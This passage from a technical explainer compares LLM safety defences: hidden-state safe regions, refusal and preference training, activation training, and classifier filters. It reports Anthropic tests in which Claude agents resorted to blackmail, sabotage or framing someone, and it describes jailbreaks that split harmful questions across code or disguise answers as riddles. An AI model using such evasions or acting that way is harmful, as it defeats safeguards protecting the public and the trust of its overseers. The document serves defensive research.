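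The theorem's inequality still holds in this example, because the barrier has risen from −12 to −2.25. The problem arises because BarrierSteer measures the slope at the proposed state but adds the change to the previous state. The slope is the same everywhere when the boundary is flat, but when the boundary is curved and the two states are far apart, the measured slope can point the wrong way.

A method can guarantee that the corrected state is inside the learned region if the region is simple enough. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses a linear classifier at each chosen layer and computes the smallest shift that brings the classifier's score into a permitted range. For the constraint x ≤ 2, this would move (3, 1) to (2, 1). The safety polytope method searches step by step for a similar correction, but its final state can still be outside the region.

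### Can enough examples guarantee the right boundary?

Learning theory addresses the second claim, that the constraints are right. Its usual framework, probably approximately correct learning, asks how many examples are enough for a learned boundary to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a polytope with t facets and a margin γ, Chen and colleagues use a result by Gottlieb and colleagues to derive this bound:

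$$m = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{t\log t}{\gamma^2}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

The number of examples required does not depend directly on the number of dimensions, so thousands of dimensions are not a problem in themselves if the margin is wide. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of examples required, and doubling the number of facets slightly more than doubles it.

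The O notation leaves out constant factors, but Gottlieb and colleagues also give a bound that includes them. Under that bound, a polytope with 30 facets and a margin of 0.1, on data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, would need tens of millions of independent examples to guarantee an error below 5%. For comparison, Tran and colleagues trained on about 2.75 million hidden states per model for their HarmBench experiments. Those states came from answers to attacks built around 320 harmful behaviours, and states from the same answer are far from independent. Such bounds usually overestimate the number of examples needed, so a polytope may well reach that error with fewer.

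Chen and colleagues say that the theory rests on strong assumptions that are "hard to verify in practice", and they name three of them.

The bound assumes a restricted kind of encoder. It accounts for the flexibility of the facets, but the safety polytope learns its encoder together with them, and the encoder has far more adjustable weights. The margin is also hard to infer from the training settings. Chen and colleagues used margins of 10 or 20 for the full BeaverTails data, but these values depend on the scale of the features and directions, while the γ in the bound is a distance inside a ball of radius 1.

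The guarantees also assume that some polytope perfectly separates the safe and unsafe examples. On the full BeaverTails data, even an ordinary neural network of similar size classified only 83% to 84% of test examples correctly, slightly more than the polytope. Perfect separation would be impossible if two identical hidden states had opposite labels, but low test accuracy alone doesn't prove that it is impossible.

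The last assumption is that training can find a good polytope if one exists. Gottlieb and colleagues prove that finding one with close to the fewest possible facets is computationally hard, even when a perfect one exists and has a margin. Their algorithm allows extra facets, but its running time grows roughly as the number of examples raised to the power 1/γ², where γ is the margin. For a margin of 0.1, that is the 100th power. They also note that the Convex Polytope Machine, which the safety polytope adapts, uses heuristics with no proven limit on running time.

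Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, give a faster algorithm for many facets and narrow margins. For n dimensions, k facets and a margin ρ, its running time is

$$2^{O\left(\sqrt{n\,\log(1/\rho)\,\log k}\right)}$$

multiplied by factors that grow more slowly. With 4,096 dimensions, 30 facets and a margin of 0.1, the square root is about 179. If the hidden constant is 1, that means about 10<sup>54</sup> steps. This nearly matches known lower bounds for a broad class of algorithms, so a dramatic improvement for every possible dataset is unlikely. Real hidden states may be much easier than the worst case, and ordinary training often succeeds on problems that are hard in theory. But that success has to be measured, because the theory does not promise it.

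Patel and Vempala also give a "soft margin" version, which allows some unsafe examples to lie close to the safe region but has a correspondingly larger error. This suits hidden states better than a strict gap does, but the theorem still assumes that some polytope labels every example correctly.

Even a valid bound would apply only to new examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data. If a boundary misclassifies one in a thousand ordinary prompts, an attacker who can try thousands of prompts needs to find only one that it misclassifies.

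### From safe states to safe text

The last claim is about what later layers do with a corrected state. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can still produce unsafe text from a state that the barriers classify as safe. One reason is that the layers also use attention to read the states of earlier tokens, including the user's request, and correcting the current token's state doesn't change those.

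Cheng and Amo Alonso give conditions under which control of hidden states would extend to text, but they describe the assumptions as rigid. One assumption is that a function can recover the text's score, such as its toxicity, from the hidden state. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method whose answers are safe with a probability approaching one. This guarantee is also conditional, because its proof depends on solving a constrained decision process in the model's internal space.

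There is evidence that a model's behaviour can change while the measured geometry of its hidden states stays almost the same. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, examined 14 models, some of which other developers had altered to make them more compliant. Messenger took 16 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts and measured how far apart their hidden states lay, in standard deviations. A separate test measured how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests. These are five of the models:

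| Model | Separation | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary chat version | 5.67 | 57% |
| DarkIdol, a retrained version of that model | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary chat version | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B with its refusal direction altered | 4.54 | 100% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4, trained on data without refusals | 1.38 | 82% |

Dolphin is detectable by its low separation. The altered Gemma model's separation looks normal, but comparing it with the original shows that its refusal direction has rotated. Neither check detects DarkIdol. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger tried, and its refusal direction was intact. DarkIdol's hidden states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model complies with both.

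Across all 14 models, those with greater separation tended to comply less (correlation −0.55). Both measurements are rough, though. The 95% confidence interval for DarkIdol's separation runs from 2.4 to 6.1, and compliance was judged by searching the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases.

Messenger did not test the safety polytope or BarrierSteer. The separation scores come from prompts, while those methods also read hidden states as the model generates its answer, so they might still detect DarkIdol's harmful answers. But the result is evidence against assuming that a model will behave safely because its internal representation of harm looks normal.

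### What a conditional guarantee is good for

Tran and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee, which would require a barrier that is right about every possible prompt and answer. They aim for an approximate safe set that reduces harm in practice. A conditional guarantee also has a practical advantage, because it divides the question of safety into parts that an operator can test separately. If the software records every barrier score and correction, a harmful answer leaves a trail:

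| What the record shows for a harmful answer | Likely failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Some corrected states were still outside the safe set | The correction was too weak | More correction steps or a higher strength |
| Every state passed without correction | The learned boundary missed this kind of harm | New training examples or another barrier |
| Every corrected state ended inside the safe set | The later layers still produced harmful text | A different layer or correction direction |

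Cheng and Amo Alonso use the last kind of failure to test whether the direction that the classifier found influences the text. If the hidden states meet the constraint but the text does not change accordingly, that direction may have little influence.

A person or another model must still judge the finished text, and these tests can find only the failures that the test prompts provoke. But when a prompt gets through, the operator can use the record to start investigating.

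## What does refusal fine-tuning change, and how does a learned safe region differ?

Refusal fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so unlike a learned safe region, it needs no extra program at run time. Developers can fine-tune for refusal in several ways, which differ mainly in what the training rewards.

### Copying refusals and comparing answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful prompts with written refusals and trains the model to make each refusal more likely. For a prompt x and a refusal with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

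$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the model's probability for the next token. If the model gives "Sorry" a 10% chance of opening the answer, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1.

This method shows the model good answers but no bad ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead starts from comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. Further training then adjusts the language model to maximise

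$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that term, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model. It trains on the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l directly:

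$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the model then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. With β = 1, σ gives 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

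Training a model on preferences for helpful answers does little for safety. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on judgements of helpfulness alone. The model gave harmless answers to only 14.5% of the unsafe questions in XSTest.

### Putting a limit on harm into the training

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a learned cost c for each answer and requires the average cost to stay below a limit. Like the budget in the driving problem, this limit allows an occasional dangerous answer as long as the average stays low.

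Kim and colleagues return to the stricter rule, that every single answer must have a cost of zero or less. They show that the best policy under this rule has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers and β is 1:

| Possible answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best policy without the rule | Best policy with the rule |
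|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions (unsafe) | 50% | 2 | 78% | 0% |
| Safe overview | 30% | 1 | 17% | 80% |
| Refusal | 20% | 0 | 4% | 20% |

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because the true rewards and costs are unknown and a model can write too many possible answers to enumerate. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, relabels the training pairs instead. If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the safe answer becomes the preferred one. If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair. Ordinary DPO then runs on the remaining pairs, with an optional margin to widen the gap between safe and unsafe answers.

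When Kim and colleagues removed the pairs with an unsafe winner instead of making the swap, the model answered 26.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions harmlessly, compared with 100% for SafeDPO. Like the safety polytope, SafeDPO benefits from correctly labeled unsafe examples.

SafeDPO also proves that its training has the same optimum as the strict rule, as long as the starting model gives safe answers at least a minimum probability on every prompt. A real training run only approaches that optimum. On the test set that accompanied the training data, an automated judge rated about 97% of SafeDPO's answers harmless. Human raters gave it a safety score of 0.943, against 0.932 for Safe RLHF, and rated the two about equally helpful. SafeDPO is simpler and achieved similar results on that data, though it refused more of XSTest's harmless questions.

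SafeDPO and the safety polytope both set hard constraints. SafeDPO's constraint covers finished answers, which are what people care about, but it applies only during training, so new answers aren't checked against it. The polytope checks every token of every answer, but only through the token's hidden state. A jailbreak that gets past a SafeDPO model's training meets no further obstacle unless a polytope is also in place, in which case it must also keep the hidden states inside the polytope.

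### Teaching the written policy

In preference training, a model learns rules indirectly, from thousands of judgments about which responses are better. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI first trains such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then adds the relevant part of its safety policy to each safety-related prompt and has a model reason about the policy before answering. A judge model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the remaining examples, so the new model has to recall the rules itself. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with the judge rewarding good answers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police can't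 trace. The o1 model decodes the request, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

A model's old behaviour can survive fine-tuning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models on the reasoning of larger ones and drew eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many prompts where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The researchers then compared the hidden state at the end of each answer with the state that the model's earlier version computes for the same text. The two states tended to be more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones, which suggests that the model had reverted to its earlier behaviour when it gave unsafe answers.

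Choosing the least similar of the eight answers cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. It also lowered mathematics scores by roughly 8% and general knowledge scores by roughly 11%, and it requires generating eight answers for every reply. Training changed only a small set of added weights, which may have left more of the original behaviour in place than full training would.

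### From refusals to safe completions

A refusal depends on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of two prompts that ask for the same technical data about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

OpenAI therefore changed the training for GPT-5. The model now learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays at a harmless level of detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

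$$r = h \cdot s$$

Full instructions for something dangerous might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of zero. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Only a clear violation is certain to get zero, and a slightly risky answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 gets 0.72, more than the safe overview. The product therefore allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness, which SafeDPO's strict rule forbids.

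The cleanest evidence comes from two versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so they weren't simply rating how well the model followed it. In automated grading, however, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

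Failures also became milder. On questions related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a similar aim and uses steering at run time to turn refusals into explanations and constructive suggestions.

### What refusal training leaves inside the model

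In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the space of hidden states largely controlled whether the chat models they studied refused requests. Training on thousands of refusals could in principle have changed the models in thousands of unrelated ways.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) cites later work that found several independent directions, some tied to distinct features of safety. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model can represent harmfulness partly separately from refusal. That would explain why DarkIdol, the retrained Llama model, recognises harmful requests but complies with them. Refusal training mostly changes what the model does once it has recognised a harmful request. A learned safe region uses that recognition directly, so it could still work on a model that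 no longer refuses.

Labunets offers an explanation for why refusal ends up so concentrated, which is that training refusals tend to begin with the same words. In the earlier example with two candidate tokens, "Use" has the list (1, 0) and a probability of 73%, and "Sorry" has (0, 1) and 27%. If the training answer begins with "Sorry", the loss falls fastest when the hidden state moves along

$$\gamma(\text{Sorry}) - \sum_y p(y)\,\gamma(y) = (0,1) - (0.73,\, 0.27) = (-0.73,\, 0.73)$$

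A second harmful prompt with a different hidden state produces different probabilities, but its push follows the same diagonal because there are only two tokens. With a full vocabulary, the pushes vary more, but each still includes the list for "Sorry".

Labunets measures how concentrated such pushes are by their stable rank, which is roughly the effective number of directions in a set of vectors. For the first-token targets, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common first token. It is about 1.1 if 90% of the refusals begin with the same token, and 10 if ten first tokens are equally common. This number can fall or rise as the pushes pass through the rest of the network to the hidden states.

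In experiments on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank inside the model. Refusals also held up better when Labunets removed a single direction. A concentrated mechanism is generally easier to disable than one spread over many directions. Varying the wording takes a developer little effort, so the idea is worth testing on larger models, where it may not work as well.

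### Training the weights through the hidden states

Some methods combine the two approaches. They change the weights, as refusal training does, but their losses act on hidden states, either in addition to text or instead of it. In the formulas below, h₀ is a hidden state in the original model and h_θ is the corresponding state in the model being trained.

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, push the states of harmful examples away from where they used to be. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, describe the target as a set of directions at right angles to the original ones. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the loss is

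$$\mathcal{L} = \big[\cos\big(h_0(x_{\text{harm}}),\, h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}})\big)\big]_+ + \big\lVert h_0(x_{\text{safe}}) - h_\theta(x_{\text{safe}}) \big\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a harmful example's state was (3, 1), a new state of (−1, 3) brings the first term to zero. The second term keeps the states of harmless examples close to their original values. The loss doesn't determine what the model writes from the new state, so a harmful answer may end in nonsense rather than the apology a model trained to refuse would give.

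Latent adversarial training leaves the target in the text and makes the path to it harder to disturb. At each step, a search looks for the small change δ to the hidden state that does the most to prevent a safe answer. The weights then change so that the model gives the safe answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x,\; h + \delta\big)$$

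If the state is (3, 1) and ε is 0.5, training pushes the later layers to produce a refusal from every point within 0.5 of (3, 1). The safety polytope and BarrierSteer simply rely on those layers to write safe text once a state is inside the boundary.

Activation consistency training (ACT) uses pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a jailbreak that disguises it. Shah and colleagues train the model so that the disguised version produces the same hidden states as the plain one:

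$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{disguised}})[\ell, t] - h_0(x_{\text{plain}})[\ell, t] \big\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over all layers ℓ and the last few tokens t that both prompts share, usually about six formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. Applying the same loss to harmless prompts, each paired with itself, keeps ordinary behaviour stable.

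ACT pushes the state in the opposite direction from a run-time correction. Suppose the plain request ends at (3, 1), where the model refuses, and the jailbreak ends at (1, 1), where it complies. With the constraint x ≤ 2, the jailbreak's state counts as safe, so a polytope would leave it unchanged. ACT moves it to (3, 1), where the model refuses. ACT can therefore only extend a refusal the model already has. If the model also complies with the plain request, matching the two states doesn't help. Combining the methods would need care, because a polytope that pulled the state back to (2, 1) might undo part of the defence.

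Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models on about 100 such pairs each. On four of them, standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, and general knowledge scores fell by a few points. In one example, the model still refused after they replaced its reasoning with text that agreed to a harmful request. Most of the defence was a roughly constant shift at the start of the answer, and adding that one direction to the untrained model also made it refuse jailbreaks. Training on hidden states had therefore produced another fairly concentrated mechanism, close to a steering vector.

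### How far does safety training carry over?

Safety training is of limited use if it works only in situations that resemble the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional tests in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. These tests concern the model's own conduct, so they apply to refusals of users' requests only by analogy.

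Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the training answers also explained why the assistant acted as it did, the rate fell to about 3%, so adding the reasons had a larger effect than showing the behaviour alone.

Training on lookalike scenarios improved the test score but not the results of separate, broader audits, so a developer who did this would lose a warning sign and gain little safety. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked better. About 3 million tokens of this data reduced the misbehaviour rate to around 1%, as low as with 85 million tokens of lookalike scenarios, and improved the audit results too. The result depended heavily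 on the quality of the answers. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, while the tests had the model use software tools. In situations its safety training didn't cover, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about rogue AIs. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

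OpenAI got a less encouraging result than Anthropic from a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs before its final training stages. The choice of documents made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, documents and later training all differ, but they show that documents alone are not a dependable fix.

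Other evidence also suggests that fixes can carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic notes that the study did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

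Even so, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes because they come from the best of many attempts. Learned safe regions probably have the same problem, as the "opposite day" experiment suggested.

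### When later training wears refusals away

Anyone can download an open model, train it further on code or customer service, and publish the result. This training adjusts the same weights that produce refusals, usually without examples of refusing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites earlier work in which even harmless training data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

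Han and Takahashi checked whether this happens in practice by comparing eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B with the official chat version. The relatives' safety scores averaged 4.9 points lower on a 100-point scale. One of the eight is the raw model from before any chat training, so its lower score is not a case of erosion. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. A coding version lost about 3 points, a function-calling version lost almost 6, and another general chat version gained 6. A version with its refusals deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points, so the score may not be very sensitive to refusal. Among relatives of Qwen3-1.7B, average safety did not fall, and the main change was more over-refusal.

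The proposed repair, the Safety Direction Adapter, needs no training. It computes a safety direction once from the official chat model and adds it to each related model as a rank-1 update, which changes a weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, that means storing 4,096 numbers instead of 4.2 million. An operator can attach or remove the update at any time.

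On the Llama models, the adapter raised safety by 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost. Over-refusal and general ability hardly changed, so the adapter did not restore the 9.5 points of general ability that the relatives had lost. On the Qwen models, safety also improved, but helpfulness fell more clearly. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the repair withstands adaptive attacks.

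Further training can also make a learned safe region unreliable, because it shifts the hidden states while the boundary stays fixed. Han and Takahashi cite conflicting evidence on how serious this is. In one study, refusal directions transferred poorly from a base model to its further-trained version, while in another they stayed stable enough to steer several derived models. An operator who fine-tunes a model with a polytope attached should therefore retest the polytope before relying on it.

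### What must be retrained, inspected and released?

The approaches place different demands on the people who maintain a model:

| | Refusal training | Weight training on hidden states | Learned safe region at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| To change what counts as harmful | Retrain the model | Retrain the model | Retrain the small program |
| After further fine-tuning | Test the refusals and repair them if needed | Test the defence and repeat the training if needed | Test whether the boundary still fits |
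| What an operator can inspect | Answers and any written reasoning | Answers, plus how far the states moved in training | A score for every constraint at every token |
| When the weights are public | The refusals come with them | The defence comes with them | The program is separate, and users can leave it out |

Deliberative alignment belongs in the first column even though its policy is written in plain text. OpenAI removes that text from the prompts before training, so the model relies on what it learned about the rules in training. Editing the policy has no effect on the model until OpenAI retrains it.

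Written reasoning is useful to inspect, but it may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Good behaviour on test prompts is also weak evidence of safety. Jiang and colleagues built small models that matched their originals on behavioural tests and even on a probe's readings, yet complied with most harmful requests after a small, targeted change to their hidden states. Constraint scores give an operator more to inspect, but they could miss such a weakness, as that probe did.

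Training has its clearest advantage when a model's weights are released publicly, because trained refusals at least stay in the weights until somebody trains them out, deliberately or by accident. Some run-time corrections can also be built into the weights, as the Safety Direction Adapter does with a fixed direction. The corrections of the safety polytope and BarrierSteer are different for every hidden state, so no single rank-1 update can reproduce them. A developer who wanted to release them inside the weights would have to train the model to imitate its own corrected behaviour, which would again be a form of fine-tuning.

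## How do output filters work, and what changes when they read hidden states?

An output filter leaves the model unchanged and controls whether the user sees what it writes. The filter needs its own way of recognising harm, usually a second, dedicated language model. Running a second model on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic and Google now do much of the checking with probes, which read hidden states that the first model has already computed. A probe can draw the same kind of boundary as a learned safe region, but the two methods differ in what the software does when a state crosses it.

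### From a written policy to a blocked answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a given field. The classifiers are named after their "constitution", a written policy on what the model may and may not help with. Language models use this policy to write harmful and harmless synthetic conversations, and Anthropic fine-tunes another language model on them to score how likely a text is to break the policy. If the policy changes, Anthropic generates new examples and retrains the classifier without changing the model that talks to users.

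*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this system to compare it with newer designs. The rebuilt version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, reads the prompt, and a smaller internal model reads the answer.

The filter refuses a conversation when its score exceeds a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which the filter refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For 10,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the tenth-highest score. A lower threshold would stop more attacks but also more harmless answers.

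The answer classifier works in streaming mode, updating its score as the model writes. If the score crosses the threshold, the software stops the answer. Judging an answer this way is harder than judging a finished text, because the classifier has to score an incomplete answer and a single false alarm at any point cuts off a harmless answer.

The operator can also respond more gently. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that run at once, each for a different kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. This changes the answer without directly editing the hidden states.

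Anyone can download similar filters, known as guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Their main practical drawbacks, according to Ronchetti (2026) in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, are that they delay every request and need new labelled data and more fine-tuning when the policy changes.

A developer can avoid the fine-tuning by using a general-purpose model as the filter. According to the forum post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, asking such a model whether a question was "harmful or not" worked much better than several specialised products. Yet such a model can still answer questions it recognises as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. Both models are now old, but their behaviour shows why a filter can help even if it is no more capable than the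 model it guards.

A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting also switched off logging, but it would not have removed refusals trained into the model.

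### Why read the answer together with the question?

The 2025 design checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful question across a larger text so that the prompt classifier never receives it in one piece. In one example, the attacker hides single words of the question in the functions of a computer program, then asks the model to put the words together and answer in the same unusual format.

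An obfuscation attack disguises the answer. In one example, the user poses a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", with clues that identify the two ingredients as hydrogen and salt. The answer describes how to make hydrochloric acid, but to a classifier that reads only the answer, it looks like a short fantasy story. Other attackers told the model to call chemical ingredients "food flavorings".

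A classifier can learn to read some disguised text without seeing the prompt. One example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Private codes that exist only in that conversation are harder.

These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions on a difficult science test when it wrote normally. Under two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two attack scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

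Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as it appears. It needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier worked well when given both. In tests with human attackers, serious breaches per attempt fell by about half.

The extra context may not explain all of that improvement. The older system used a smaller model to read the answers, while the exchange classifier used the larger Haiku model for everything. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The examples of private codes are stronger evidence for reading both sides of the exchange, because no classifier can reliably decode "winter's breath" without the clues.

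### Escalating before refusing

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it that used about a third as much compute as the large one. If the small classifier flags an exchange, the exchange goes to the large one, and only the large one can trigger a refusal.

In this arrangement, called a cascade, false alarms from the small classifier do little harm because a flag only triggers a check by the large classifier. The small classifier can flag 10% of all traffic, which would be too much if each flag meant a refusal. Its threshold can therefore be low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. But if the small classifier misses an attack, the large classifier never checks it.

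The cost is easy to estimate. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about 0.33, and sending a tenth of the traffic onwards adds 0.10. The average is 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Once the small classifier dominates the bill, the next saving has to come from replacing it with something cheaper. The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses an activation probe:

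| System | Compute relative to the 2025 design | Exchanges that the largest classifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | all prompts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | all |
| Small text classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Probe, then a large text classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

The text cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, and the final system uses more than 40 times less. The final system also uses about 29 times less compute than the 2025 design. Of the cascade's 5.4-fold saving, a factor of three comes from switching to an updated large classifier, and the rest comes from running that classifier on only part of the traffic.

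The probe uses almost no compute, so the average comes from the 5.5% of exchanges that go to the large classifier, or 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the whole filter's extra compute at about 1%, whereas the original system added 23%. The final system also refused less production traffic than the original.

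### A probe that lets a harmless beginning turn harmful

The probe gives every token a score, using a weighted sum of its hidden states:

$$z_t = w^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here ψ_t is a list that joins the hidden states of token t from all layers, and w and b are learned. A positive score means that the estimated probability of harm is above 50%. For a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, computing the score takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

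Single tokens are unreliable, so the training procedure averages the scores over a window of M = 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If 15 tokens in a 16-token window score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, so the single high score doesn't raise an alarm. When the probe is in use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the software stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

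As with the safety polytope, the training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe must score every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share an opening and every token counts equally, the probe's best prediction for that opening is a 50% chance of harm, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the tokens. If ℓ_t is the ordinary classification loss at token t, the total loss is

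$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t\, \ell_t, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_{s}/\tau}}$$

The weights ω add up to 1, and tokens with high scores get nearly all of the weight. The setting τ controls how strongly, and Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. Suppose an exchange has just two scored positions, −4 in the opening and 3 later on:

| True label | Loss at the opening | Loss later on | Equal weights | Weighted by score |
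|---|---|---|---|---|
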